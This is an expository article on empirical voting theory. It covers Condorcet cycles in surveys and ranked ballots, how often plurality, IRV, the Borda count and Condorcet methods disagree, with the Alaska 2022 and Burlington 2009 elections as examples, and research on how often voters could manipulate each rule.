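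Johnson may have done well in the other survey because he was little known. Igersheim and colleagues cite a 2016 Gallup poll in which two-thirds of Americans did not know who Johnson and Stein were, and they point out that people may rate an unknown candidate in the middle of the scale or at the bottom. A candidate whom many people rate in the middle for lack of information can do very well against two widely disliked candidates. Barbaro and Kurella rank unknown candidates last, which has the opposite effect.

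The form of the question can also change the winner. When the second group ranked their top three candidates, 51% put Clinton above Sanders, although the group's ratings favoured Sanders. Surveys may therefore be better at showing that some candidate beats all the others than at showing which one.

The CSES data also cover Romania's 2009 presidential election, where Warren Smith had inferred a cycle from campaign polls. In the survey, Mircea Geoană beat each of his rivals head-to-head, and only about 6% of resamples contained a cycle. But Geoană narrowly lost the official count to Traian Băsescu, and a survey cannot reliably show who won a contest that close, so there may still have been a cycle.

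### Unbeaten parties without a strict winner

*The Core of the Party System* (Desai and Kalandrakis 2022) analyzed the same kind of ratings in 196 CSES surveys from 56 countries. It found no Condorcet winner in 113 of the surveys (58%), which seems to contradict the main finding, but every survey had at least one party that no other party beat.

The difference is in how they treat indifferent respondents. Barbaro and Kurella leave them out of the comparison. Desai and Kalandrakis require a Condorcet winner to be strictly preferred to each rival by at least half of all respondents, so each indifferent respondent counts against it. In the Dutch survey, D66 beat the VVD by 342 to 327, but 342 is only 36% of the 938 respondents, so D66 would not qualify.

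For the same reason, a party can easily be unbeaten under their definition, because a rival beats it only by winning over a majority of all respondents. None of the three Dutch parties manages this against either of the other two, which makes all three unbeaten among themselves. Across the 196 surveys, 566 of 1,176 parties were unbeaten, or almost three per survey. (Desai and Kalandrakis counted a party as unbeaten, or as a Condorcet winner, unless the data gave statistically significant evidence against it.)

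Both findings can therefore be true. Most of these elections had a party that came out ahead in every comparison, but often a large share of respondents were indifferent. An election without a strict winner in Desai and Kalandrakis's sense doesn't necessarily have a cycle. An election with unbeaten parties in their sense can still have a cycle in Barbaro and Kurella's sense, since three parties could lead one another in a circle by 37% to 36% and all count as unbeaten. Leaving out the indifferent seems reasonable for choosing a winner, because elections also ignore people who abstain. But a Condorcet winner may then lack the support of a majority of the whole electorate, which matters for anyone who wants to call its victory the will of the people.

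Some of the indifference may not be real. Desai and Kalandrakis think many respondents rank their favourite parties accurately and then give the same low score to several others. Barbaro and Kurella broke such ties by adding a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating. Only four elections then had cycles in more than 5% of the trials. However, random numbers split the indifferent respondents about evenly, so this test cannot reveal a cycle in preferences that people have but did not report.

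Desai and Kalandrakis also warn that respondents may overstate how much they like successful parties. The CSES teams interview people after the election, so this bias could make the winning party look stronger against every rival than it was on polling day, and cycles look rarer than they were.

### Parties, policies and districts

The surveys cover only the parties and candidates that people were asked to rate. Most US presidential elections are missing because the CSES collected ratings of only two candidates in them. Contests with many similar candidates may be more prone to cycles, as Levmore expected of party primaries. Song gives a possible example from a Monmouth University poll in spring 2015, which asked about head-to-head contests between four potential Republican presidential candidates. Three of them formed a cycle at the top.

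A party that beats all its existing rivals can still lose to a new party with a different position. Desai and Kalandrakis illustrate this with five voters and four parties placed on a plane. A majority prefers party A to each of the other three, and still would if the parties or voters moved slightly. But a fifth party at some other point on the plane would beat A. So the surveys provide good evidence about elections, where voters choose from a short list, but much weaker evidence about legislatures, where members can keep proposing new policies.

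The treatment of unrated parties seems to matter less. Barbaro and Kurella replaced each missing rating with the median of everyone else's ratings of that party and repeated their analysis. This changed some of the Condorcet winners but did not meaningfully change how often cycles occurred.

A more serious limitation is that they treat each country as a single district. In all six Canadian elections in their data, the Condorcet loser is the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, so most Canadians cannot vote for it. A cycle involving the Bloc in a Quebec district could easily disappear in the national totals. *Plurality Rule, Majority Principle and Indeterminacy in German Elections* (Barbaro and Steiner, 2023) uses survey data to simulate voters' rankings of the district candidates in Germany's 2017 election, and finds Condorcet winners at that level too. But simulated rankings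 depend on the assumptions used to produce them, so the ranked ballots from American cities and Scottish wards remain better evidence about local contests.

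## How often voting rules disagree about the winner

Cycles are very rare, which undermines Riker's claim that majorities usually lack a coherent preference, but not his claim that the winner depends on the voting rule as well as on the voters. Even when there is a Condorcet winner, plurality, IRV and the Borda count can elect someone else, and a losing candidate's presence can change the result, which violates IIA. But on real ranked ballots, the common rules all choose the same winner about 85% of the time, and IRV elects the Condorcet winner in 98% to 99% of the elections that have one.

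### Alaska and Burlington

In August 2022, Alaska used IRV to fill its only seat in the US House of Representatives after the sitting member died. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin. Graham-Squire and McCune sorted the ballots into nine types, leaving out write-in candidates:

| First choice | Second choice | Ballots |
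|---|---|---|
| Begich | Palin | 27,070 |
| Begich | Peltola | 15,478 |
| Begich | (none) | 11,262 |
| Palin | Begich | 34,078 |
| Palin | Peltola | 3,659 |
| Palin | (none) | 21,237 |
| Peltola | Begich | 47,407 |
| Peltola | Palin | 4,647 |
| Peltola | (none) | 23,733 |

Peltola had 75,787 first choices, Palin 58,974 and Begich 53,810. Begich was therefore eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,265 to 86,044. But 34,078 of Palin's supporters ranked Begich second, so 87,888 voters preferred Begich to Peltola and only 79,446 preferred Peltola to Begich. (Graham-Squire and McCune's text gives different totals for Begich against Peltola, but these are the sums of their table.) Voters also preferred Begich to Palin, by 101,217 to 63,621. Begich was therefore the Condorcet winner, and Palin, who loses to both rivals head to head, was the Condorcet loser.

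Palin was also a spoiler, since Begich would have won if she had withdrawn and the other rankings had stayed the same. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) illustrates this with a story about an electorate that chooses Begich over Peltola, then switches to Peltola when Palin is added to the list.

On these ballots, instant-runoff voting also violates IIA exactly as Arrow defined it, with the same three candidates throughout. Suppose 2,583 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had swapped the two. Palin would have been eliminated instead of Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. The collective order of Begich and Peltola would have reversed even though no voter had changed how they ranked those two against each other.

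Incomplete ballots probably don't explain this result. For Peltola to be the real majority choice over Begich, about 70% of the 21,237 voters who listed only Palin would have had to prefer Peltola to Begich. Among Palin's supporters who gave a second choice, only 10% did. A better objection is that Palin's withdrawal might have changed who voted. Peltola would still have beaten Begich if Palin had withdrawn and a quarter of the 34,078 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed at home. When the three candidates ran again in November, with a fourth who got less than 2% of the vote, Peltola was the Condorcet winner and won.

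The 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, was even more sensitive to the rule. After the weaker candidates had dropped out, Kurt Wright had 3,297 first choices, Bob Kiss 2,982 and Andy Montroll 2,554. Montroll was next to go, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. But Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Applying other rules to the ballots in these two elections gives the following winners:

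| Rule | Burlington 2009 | Alaska, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Wright | Peltola |
| Two-round system | Kiss | Peltola |
| IRV (the rule in force) | Kiss | Peltola |
| Borda count | Montroll | Begich |
| Condorcet methods | Montroll | Begich |

Neither election had a cycle. McCune and Wilson point out in their study of weak winners that when one of three candidates is a Condorcet winner, IRV fails to elect that candidate only if he or she has the fewest first choices. Otherwise, the Condorcet winner reaches the second round and, by definition, beats the one remaining opponent.

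A candidate in the political centre can easily have the fewest first choices because rivals on both sides compete for the same supporters, which reformers call a "center squeeze". Of the Alaskans who ranked at least two candidates, 94% put Begich first or second, so their preferences were close to single-peaked, with Begich in the middle. Single-peaked preferences prevent cycles, but they can produce the squeeze that makes IRV and Condorcet methods disagree.

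### Agreement on the same ballots

Calia and colleagues applied several rules to 521 single-winner elections, mostly for public office. This table shows how often each pair chose the same winner:

| | IRV | Borda count | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 91.4% | 89.4% | 91.3% |
| IRV | | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| Borda count | | | 94.8% |

The last column covers only the 99% of elections that had a Condorcet winner. All the rules agreed in 85.4% of the elections. These rules include Baldwin's method, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

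The result for IRV was similar in Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 American elections, none of which had a first-round majority. Of the 181 elections that had a Condorcet winner, IRV failed to elect that candidate in two (1.1%), Burlington and Alaska.

In the largest study of this kind, researchers at the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analyzed about 4,000 ranked elections in 2024 and 2025, roughly half of them political. Their summary reports that IRV and Condorcet methods agree "an overwhelming amount of the time" but gives no percentage. *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting*, a pro-reform article in The Fulcrum, adds that plurality performed worst. More than half of the political elections were Scottish council contests, according to the Wellesley College data site, and most of those filled several seats, so the study is weaker evidence about single-winner elections than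 its size suggests.

These rates probably overstate agreement in competitive elections, because the data include many lopsided contests. In the 69 elections from trade unions and similar bodies, which Calia and colleagues suspect were closer, plurality and IRV agreed only 79.7% of the time. Short ballots probably also raise the rates. About four in ten voters list only one candidate, and if every voter did, all the rules would always agree.

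Voting rules disagree most often when the leading candidates are nearly tied. In the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election, James Bray won under IRV and would have won under plurality and Condorcet methods. The Borda count would have elected a rival with 39,518 points to his 39,424. Only 51% of voters with a preference between the two favored Bray, so the choice of rule effectively decided a near tie.

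The Borda count's result can also depend on how officials treat candidates whom a voter leaves unranked. Among the last three candidates in the Minneapolis election that had a cycle, Yusra Arab comes first, Cam Gordon second and Robin Wonsley Worlobah last if a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and an unranked candidate none. If ballots that list only one name instead give each of the other two candidates one point, the order reverses. Neither method is obviously correct, and an election law would have to specify one in advance.

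All these comparisons assume that voters would rank the candidates the same way under every rule. That assumption is weakest for plurality, because voters with only one choice may abandon a favourite who has little chance of winning. The 91% agreement between plurality and the Condorcet winner is therefore an estimate for sincere voters, and the rate in actual plurality elections could be higher or lower.

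### How often there is a spoiler

Calia and colleagues also looked for spoilers in 444 elections by removing losing candidates from the ballots and recounting. They found 29 under plurality (6.5 per 100 elections), 8 under the Borda count (1.8) and 5 under IRV (1.1). The share of elections affected may be slightly lower than these rates, since one election can have two spoilers. For example, in a plurality election between Burlington's three leading candidates, Kiss and Montroll would both have been spoilers, because either could have beaten Wright head-to-head.

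Three of the 182 IRV elections (1.6%) in Graham-Squire and McCune's data had a spoiler: Burlington, Alaska and the Minneapolis election. Burlington and Alaska necessarily had one because the Condorcet winner lost in both. Graham-Squire and McCune allow a group of losing candidates to count as a spoiler, and if everyone except the actual winner and the Condorcet winner withdraws, the Condorcet winner wins.

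Condorcet methods are highly resistant to spoilers because a candidate who beats every rival still does so after one of them withdraws. These methods can have a spoiler only when there is no Condorcet winner, which happens in about 1% of real ranked elections. Arrow's theorem guarantees that Condorcet methods violate at least one of its conditions for some set of ballots, but in real elections an irrelevant candidate very rarely changes their winner.

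### Parties that come first

National elections give a less reassuring picture. Using the survey ratings from 253 elections, Barbaro and Kurella checked what happened to the party or candidate that was the Condorcet winner:

| Type of election | Came first | Led the government | Joined the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary, plurality (26) | 68% | 88% | 92% |
| Parliamentary, proportional (135) | 61% | 66% | 89% |
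| Parliamentary, mixed (51) | 82% | 73% | 98% |
| Presidential (41) | 79% | 78% | |

Mixed systems combine seats for individual districts with seats that parties receive in proportion to their votes. The differences between systems are uncertain, especially those involving plurality, whose 90% confidence interval is 51% to 81%. The data therefore don't show that plurality puts the Condorcet winner first more often than proportional representation does.

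Coming first also matters less under proportional representation than in a presidential election, where the candidate who comes first usually takes the whole office. In a proportional system, a party with 12% of the votes gets about 12% of the seats, whether it comes first or fourth, and several parties normally have to combine to form a majority. D66, the Condorcet winner in the Dutch election of 2017, came only fourth but joined the governing coalition. A centrist party can have much more influence than its size suggests, because potential partners on both sides need it. So the 61% figure does not mean that proportional representation gave power to the wrong party in 39% of elections.

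However, joining a coalition is easier than winning a presidency because coalitions include several parties, so the 89% who joined a government are not all successes for the rule. Condorcet losers joined the government after 13% of proportional elections and after no plurality elections.

For presidential elections, 79% is a more direct measure, and it is well below the 91% for plurality on ranked ballots. National contests are probably more competitive than many local ones, but a survey can also misidentify the Condorcet winner in a close race, which would make the rule look worse than it was. The most extreme case is Mexico's 2000 election. Vicente Fox won the most votes although he was the Condorcet loser in the survey, and the survey's Condorcet winner, Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, came third. A single survey is weak evidence for such a large reversal, but Burlington's ballots show that plurality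 can produce one.

Barbaro and Kurella also found that 93.4% of Borda winners were Condorcet winners, close to the 94.8% agreement on ranked ballots. The Borda and Condorcet winners can differ even when a majority has the same first choice. In the example of drinks for the reception, beer won the majority vote and coffee won the Borda count.

### Weak and moderate winners

Counting disagreements doesn't show how serious they are. If IRV passes over the Condorcet winner for someone almost as widely liked, few voters have much reason to complain. McCune and Wilson therefore asked how often IRV elects the weakest of three candidates. IRV can elect the candidate with the lowest Borda score or the most last-place rankings, but it cannot elect the one with the fewest first choices or, unless there are ties, the Condorcet loser.

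The study reduced elections with more than three candidates to the last three under instant-runoff voting (IRV). It filled in ballots that listed only one name by copying the pattern of other voters with the same favourite. IRV elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 1 of 401 American elections and 1 of 325 Australian ones. It elected the candidate with the most last places in 2.7% of the American elections and 5.8% of the Australian ones. In Scotland, the candidate with the most last places won 9.0% of the elections, but this fell to 3.4% when the study kept only one candidate from each party.

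Their simulations gave higher rates when voters formed two sharply separated camps. In the most polarized two-dimensional model, IRV elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score 12% of the time if everyone ranked all three candidates. If 35% of voters listed only a favourite, it elected the candidate with the greatest total distance from the voters 21% of the time. Real ballots cannot confirm the second figure, because they do not record the distances between voters and candidates.

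Condorcet methods can elect the candidate with the fewest first choices. Supporters of these methods see such a winner as an acceptable compromise, but McCune and Wilson doubt that voters would often tolerate a winner who seemed to have the fewest votes.

Supporters of Condorcet methods also expect them to elect more moderate candidates. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz tested this with simulated voters, using a large American survey to place them on a line between left and right. They drew four voters at random as candidates and assumed everyone ranked all four from nearest to farthest. Condorcet winners were usually much closer to the median voter than IRV winners.

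McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, repeated the exercise with less ideal voters. Some left distant candidates off their ballots, some abstained when no candidate was close, and some misjudged where the candidates stood. With ideal voters in a polarized version of Alaska's electorate, the IRV winner was on average 36% further from the median than the Condorcet winner. Adding all three kinds of behaviour reduced the gap by about a third in Alaska and three-quarters in Michigan, and largely eliminated it in most states.

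Incomplete ballots had the largest effect, and they mainly hurt the Condorcet methods. A voter on the far left may prefer a centrist to a conservative but rank neither. That ballot then doesn't count for the centrist in the head-to-head comparison with the conservative, so the less moderate candidate can win it. The size of the effect depends on how far down their ballots voters go. McCune and colleagues chose cut-off distances that reproduced the usual rate of one-name ballots, but had no direct evidence that voters leave candidates off because of distance. When voters shortened their ballots at random instead, more of the gap remained.

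### When a paradox is common

These results make IRV look fairly well behaved, but the reinforcement paradox appears in about a quarter of real IRV elections (McCune and Wilson, 2025, *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*). In this paradox, a candidate wins in each of two groups of voters but loses when their ballots are combined.

The Alaska election contains an example. One group consists of 12 of the state's 40 House districts plus the overseas ballots, and the other consists of the remaining 28 districts. (These figures include 12 more ballots for Peltola than the table above.)

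| First choices | Begich | Palin | Peltola | Who drops out | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 districts and overseas | 12,453 | 17,647 | 12,437 | Peltola | Begich beats Palin 20,348 to 18,477 |
| Other 28 districts | 41,357 | 41,327 | 63,362 | Palin | Begich beats Peltola 65,929 to 65,905 |
| Whole state | 53,810 | 58,974 | 75,799 | Begich | Peltola beats Palin 91,277 to 86,044 |

Begich narrowly avoids last place in both groups because a different rival finishes behind him in each. In the combined count, both rivals are ahead of him. This cannot happen under plurality or the Borda count, where a candidate's statewide total is the sum of the local totals. Precincts using IRV must therefore send enough information about the rankings for a central count, not just their local winners.

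McCune and Wilson reduced 416 elections to three candidates and found that 103 of them (24.8%) could produce the paradox. This test is very permissive because any division of the ballots counts if both groups elect the same candidate, who loses overall, even if the groups don't correspond to places, parties or anything else. When McCune and Wilson required the division to follow precinct boundaries, only 9 of 304 elections (3.0%) qualified. Even in the Alaskan example, which follows district boundaries, Begich avoids elimination by 16 votes in one group and 30 in the other, which suggests how carefully someone would have to choose the districts.

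The rate depends on how the paradox is defined. Some earlier researchers generated two separate elections and counted a paradox only if both had the same winner and the combined election had a different one. They measured how often two given electorates would produce the paradox, whereas McCune and Wilson started with a completed election and searched for a way to divide its voters that would produce it.

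The no-show paradox, in which some voters would get a better result by not voting, is much rarer. Graham-Squire and McCune found it in only one of their 182 elections, in Alaska, where Begich would have won if 5,400 voters who ranked Palin first and him second had stayed home. Researchers can also search many groups of voters for this paradox, but everyone in the group must prefer the new winner to the old one. The reinforcement paradox has no such restriction, so it is easier to find and gives voters less reason to complain.

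Whether an IRV winner has a majority also depends on which ballots the total includes. In 95 of the 182 elections (52%), the winner finished with less than half of all the ballots cast, because some voters had ranked neither finalist. Peltola's share in Alaska was 48.4%, but she had a majority of the voters who expressed a preference between her and Palin.

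## How often insincere votes could change the winner

Comparing rules on the same ballots assumes that voters rank the candidates honestly, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by voting insincerely. How often they can do so depends heavily on the rule. In tests on US elections and film ratings, some group of voters could have gained from insincere ballots under IRV in about 4% of cases. The share was far higher under plurality, the Borda count and approval voting, in which voters may vote for as many candidates as they like. These rates include groups of any size, although most voters act alone.

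### One voter and many

A single voter can change the winner only if the top two candidates are within about one vote of each other. Suppose a million people vote for two leading candidates, and every margin up to ten percentage points either way is equally likely. The probability of an exact tie is then about 1 in 100,000. Someone who votes for one of the two leaders instead of a preferred third candidate has roughly that chance of deciding the election.

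A group is much more likely than a single voter to be able to change the result. Durand cites a 2023 result by Lirong Xia for voters who rank the candidates at random, as in impartial culture. Under many standard rules, the probability that a group of at most B people could change the result is roughly proportional to B divided by the square root of the number of voters, until it levels off. With a million voters, the square root is 1,000, so ten people would have a chance on the order of 1%, while 1,000 people would often succeed. Real elections are usually less close than in this model, so a group normally needs to be larger.

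### What the quantitative theorems add

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that at least one profile of voters' rankings gives some voter a reason to vote insincerely. With 1,000 voters and four candidates, the number of possible profiles has 1,381 digits. If only one of them gave a voter such a reason, the problem could be ignored in practice.

Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan began a line of research that rules this out. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that if a randomly chosen voter switches to a random ballot, the switch helps that voter with non-negligible probability. The exceptions are rules that are very close to a dictatorship or to letting only two candidates win. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar result for four or more candidates, provided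 the rule treats all candidates alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition. They showed that with n voters and k candidates, the share of profiles in which some voter can gain is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ × n⁶⁷ × k¹⁶⁶).

Here ε is the smallest share of profiles in which one would have to change the winner to get a rule that nobody can manipulate.

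For 1,000 voters, four candidates and an ε of 0.1, this minimum is about 10⁻³⁵⁵, and the bound from Isaksson and colleagues is about 10⁻³³. Both are lower bounds, not estimates of how often voters can gain, and for familiar rules Xia's result gives a far higher figure. The size of the minimum matters less than how it shrinks as the electorate grows. It falls as a power of n, which is slower than the exponential fall in the share that a single profile represents.

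Some computer scientists had hoped to protect elections with rules that make it too hard to calculate which insincere ballot would help a voter. Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational difficulty cannot completely prevent voters from finding such ballots, because someone who tries changes at random will sometimes find one. However, all these theorems assume that every profile is equally likely, so we can learn little from them about real electorates.

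### Checking a real set of ballots

To test whether an election was coalitionally manipulable, researchers treat the ballots as sincere and find the winner. Then, for each losing candidate, they check whether the voters who prefer that candidate to the winner could get the candidate elected by changing their ballots in any way, while the voters who prefer the winner keep theirs. If this is possible for any losing candidate, the election was manipulable.

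Insincere votes can change a plurality winner if more voters prefer some losing candidate to the winner than voted for the winner, so checking takes one comparison per losing candidate. In Alaska's August 2022 election, Mary Peltola had 75,787 first choices, but 87,888 voters preferred Nick Begich to her and 86,044 preferred Sarah Palin. Under plurality, either candidate could have beaten Peltola with the votes of everyone who preferred them to her. The election was also manipulable under IRV, the rule in force, because Begich would have won if 2,583 of Palin's supporters had ranked him first.

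Under plurality, the smallest group that could have changed the winner was much larger. It would have taken 16,814 of Begich's supporters switching to Palin. A rate of manipulability counts only whether an opportunity existed, so it would score the two rules equally in this election.

IRV is harder to check in general, because a group may have to divide its votes among several candidates to make the others drop out in the right order. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) reports that the running time of the best exact method grows with the factorial of the number of candidates, which is about 40 million for 11 candidates.

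Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, used two collections of rankings. One comes from 162 American elections with 3 to 11 candidates. The other treats films as candidates and users of the streaming service Netflix as voters, with 2,243 sets of films that the same people had rated. Durand filled in incomplete ballots and broke ties at random, making 62 versions of each election and five of each set of films:

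| | US elections | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 10,044 | 11,215 |
| With a Condorcet winner | 99.98% | 99.30% |
| Not manipulable under IRV | 96.30% | 95.87% |

The 10,044 American profiles represent only 162 elections, so the 3.7% rate for IRV is equivalent to about six elections. In 37% of these profiles, one candidate had more than half of the first choices, which makes manipulation impossible under IRV and plurality. Among the rest, the rate for IRV was about 6%. Only 5% of the film profiles had a majority favourite, so the film result is better evidence that IRV resists manipulation in open contests, although rating films is different from electing a government.

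Filling in ballots at random could exaggerate the rates for some rules, because it gives every voter a preference between the candidates they left unranked. A voter who listed only Palin may have had no preference between Begich and Peltola, and so no reason to join a group supporting either.

Plurality was manipulable more often than IRV in both collections, and the Borda count more often than plurality. Approval voting was manipulable in more than 59% of the American profiles and more than 93% of the film profiles.

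Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, found the same pattern in the Politbarometer, the German poll in which Song looked for cycles. From respondents' ratings of politicians they built 126,637 artificial elections with three candidates each. The share that a group could have manipulated was:

| Rule | Manipulable |
|---|---|
| IRV (the same as the two-round system with three candidates) | 2.0% |
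| Minimax | 15.4% |
| Plurality | 22.5% |
| Black's procedure | 23.1% |
| Approval voting | 28.1% |
| Borda count | 37.7% |

As in other surveys, respondents had no strategic reason to answer insincerely, but many of the elections are imaginary contests between politicians who would never have run against each other.

The table partly supports Riker, who feared that anyone looking at an election result would have to suspect manipulation. Some group could have changed the result in more than a fifth of these elections under plurality, which most American elections use, and in one in fifty under IRV.

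### Why IRV resists

The 100 voters who illustrated strategic voting under plurality can also show what protects IRV:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A > B > C |
| 35 | B > A > C |
| 25 | C > B > A |

Under the Borda count, B wins with 135 points to A's 115 and C's 50. If A's 40 supporters insincerely rank B last, B falls to 95 points, C rises to 90, and A wins.

Under IRV, C drops out and B beats A by 60 to 40. To elect A, the same 40 supporters would have to make B drop out first by lifting both A and C above B's 35 first places. That would take 47 votes, 36 for A and 11 to add to C's own 25, but they have only 40.

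B is what Durand calls a super Condorcet winner, a candidate with more than an average share of first choices against any set of the other candidates. B has 35% of first choices among all three candidates, just above the 33.3% average, and gets 60% against A and 75% against C. An ordinary Condorcet winner only has to win the two-way contests.

IRV always elects a super Condorcet winner, and no group can prevent this by voting insincerely. Suppose a group wants D to win instead. At any stage of the count where both candidates remain, the voters who like the super Condorcet winner best among the remaining candidates also prefer that candidate to D, so they are not in the group and vote sincerely. They make up more than an average share of the electorate, so their candidate cannot be in last place and is never eliminated.

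Begich's result shows the difference between the two kinds of winner. He beat both rivals head-to-head, but 53,810 voters, well under a third of the total, ranked him first. The "center squeeze" that made him lose also made it possible for insincere votes to change the winner.

Super Condorcet winners existed in 96.20% of the American profiles and 94.05% of the film profiles, and they account for at least 98% of the cases in which IRV was not manipulable. The definition is demanding, but a slight general advantage is enough to meet it in a balanced contest, because every candidate has an average share.

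### A threshold for each rule

Durand worked out how large that advantage must be under different rules. The calculation uses perturbed culture, the model in which a share θ of voters holds one common ranking and the rest rank at random. Call the candidate at the top of the common ranking the favourite, and let m be the number of candidates. For plurality in a very large electorate, the steps are:

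1. The favourite receives the first choices of everyone with the common ranking and of one in m of the others, which is θ + (1 − θ)/m.
2. Half of those who rank at random prefer any given rival to the favourite, which is (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate.
3. If they all vote for the rival, the rival wins when (1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m.
4. Multiplying both sides by 2m gives m(1 − θ) > 2mθ + 2(1 − θ), which simplifies to θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

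As the electorate grows, the probability that plurality is manipulable approaches 100% when θ is below this threshold and 0% when θ is above it.

Under the two-round system, the favourite would beat the rival in the second round, so the group must keep the favourite out of it by lifting both the rival and a decoy above the favourite in the first. Sincere voters outside the group give the decoy (1 − θ)/2m of the vote, and the group must supply the rest of the votes the decoy needs. The group can do this only if θ is below (m − 3)/(5m − 3).

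For IRV the threshold is zero. Among any k remaining candidates, the favourite has θ + (1 − θ)/k of the first choices. This is more than the average of 1/k whenever θ is above zero, which makes the favourite a super Condorcet winner.

With four candidates, the thresholds are 0.20 for plurality, 0.059 for the two-round system and 0 for IRV. If θ is 0.10, the favourite has 32.5% of the first choices, and 45% of voters prefer any given rival to the favourite. Under plurality, those voters can elect the rival. Under the two-round system they would fail, because they would need to be 53.75% of the electorate to push both the rival and the decoy past the favourite.

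Durand later extended the calculation to nearly all the standard rules that use rankings. These are some of the thresholds:

| Rule | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round system | 0 | 0.059 | 0.149 |
| Minimax | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Plurality | 0.143 | 0.200 | 0.286 |
| Black's procedure | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Borda count | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.727 |

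IRV can still be manipulated at its threshold, where θ is zero. This case is called impartial culture, and no candidate has any general advantage in it. De Panafieu and colleagues calculate that in a very large electorate of this kind, IRV is manipulable 17% of the time with three candidates, 35% with four and 88% with ten. Plurality is almost always manipulable in such an electorate, and so is the two-round system with four or more candidates.

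Perturbed culture predicted the order of the rules by manipulability well, even though it is not a realistic model of an electorate and Durand did not fit it to the data. With five candidates, the predicted order closely matched the actual one in both the American elections and the film ratings, apart from a few less common rules. The model also predicts that the two-round system becomes as manipulable as minimax at nine candidates. In the film ratings, this happened at seven or eight. IRV's manipulability rate in those ratings stayed below 12% for every number of candidates up to 11.

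### Majorities that could have won

Under plurality, IRV, the Borda count and most other rules, a majority that acts together can elect any candidate it likes. If a Condorcet winner loses under such a rule, the majority that prefers that candidate to the actual winner could have changed the result. When there is a cycle at the top, some majority has the same opportunity whoever wins. But cycles are so rare that they explain very few of the opportunities under plurality or the Borda count.

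Green-Armytage and colleagues also studied voting rules that elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise use another rule, such as IRV. They proved that adding this first step never makes an election manipulable that wasn't before, provided the other rule lets any majority choose the winner by coordinating its votes. With three candidates, IRV and Condorcet-IRV are manipulable in exactly the same elections. So a society could elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one without making its elections manipulable more often than under IRV.

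However, opportunities for insincere voting can also differ in kind, which a single rate of manipulability does not measure. Condorcet-IRV would have elected Begich in Alaska. If 18,799 of the voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second had insincerely put Palin second, Palin would have appeared to beat Begich. The ballots would then have contained a cycle, and the fallback to IRV would have elected Peltola. Those voters would have defeated Begich, whom a majority preferred to Peltola, whereas the 2,583 insincere voters under ordinary IRV would have elected him.

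### How much a voter could expect to gain

Whether some group could have changed a known result is a very different question from whether a voter should vote insincerely before the result is known. The political scientists Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki studied the second question in *Susceptibility to Strategic Voting* (2024), which they summarize on the *Journal of Politics* blog. They compared plurality with IRV using preferences from 160 election surveys with about 220,000 voters.

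Eggers and Nowacki calculated how much each voter could expect to gain by casting the best possible ballot instead of a sincere one. The gain depends on how likely each ballot is to be decisive and how much the voter cares about the difference in outcome. They varied how accurately voters could predict the election and how many others were voting strategically.

The average gain from strategic voting was about five times as large under plurality as under IRV when voters could predict the election fairly precisely and few others voted strategically. The gap widened when predictions were less precise or more people voted strategically. It remained when the analysis accounted for possible effects of the voting system on preferences or the number of parties.

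But when predictions were precise and everyone else voted sincerely, more voters on average could gain something by voting insincerely under IRV than under plurality. Both findings can be true because the gains under IRV were smaller. For example, if 20% of voters could each gain ten units under plurality and 40% could each gain one unit under IRV, twice as many voters would have a reason to be insincere under IRV, but the average gain across all voters would be a fifth as large.

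Under IRV, opportunities to gain from an insincere vote typically arise when, as in Alaska, a voter's favourite and second choice are competing to reach the final round and only the second choice could beat the candidate the voter likes least. To recognise such an opportunity, the voter must predict who will drop out and who would win each possible final. Eggers and Nowacki found that these opportunities tend to disappear when voters are less certain. Under plurality, a voter usually needs to know only which two candidates are ahead.

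### Adding ballots is a different test

*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) examines 110 ranked contests: 54 Democratic primaries in New York City in 2021, 52 elections in Alaska in 2024 and four multi-seat council elections in Portland, Oregon. For each losing candidate, it calculates the smallest number of extra ballots that would have made that candidate win, and checks whether the smallest set includes any ballots that help a rival.

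In all the Alaskan contests and 43 of the New York ones, the winning strategy that needed the fewest extra ballots, within the range tested, was to add ballots only for oneself. In the other 11, some candidate could have won with fewer extra ballots if some of them supported a rival, usually to change who was eliminated first. In New York's District 23, one candidate needed extra ballots equal to 27.0% of the total when all of them supported that candidate, but only 20.3% when 2.2 points of that went to a rival. All 11 cases required additions of more than 20%, far more than a campaign could normally produce. In the Portland elections, every strategy calculated on the actual ballots also added ballots only for oneself.

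This is useful evidence about campaigns to raise turnout, but much weaker evidence about strategic voting, because the test adds new voters and leaves existing ballots unchanged. In Alaska's 2022 election, for example, Begich could have won with 5,165 extra first-choice ballots, which the test would classify as simple self-support. The test would miss that half as many Palin supporters could have produced the same result by changing their own ballots, which would have required them to vote insincerely.

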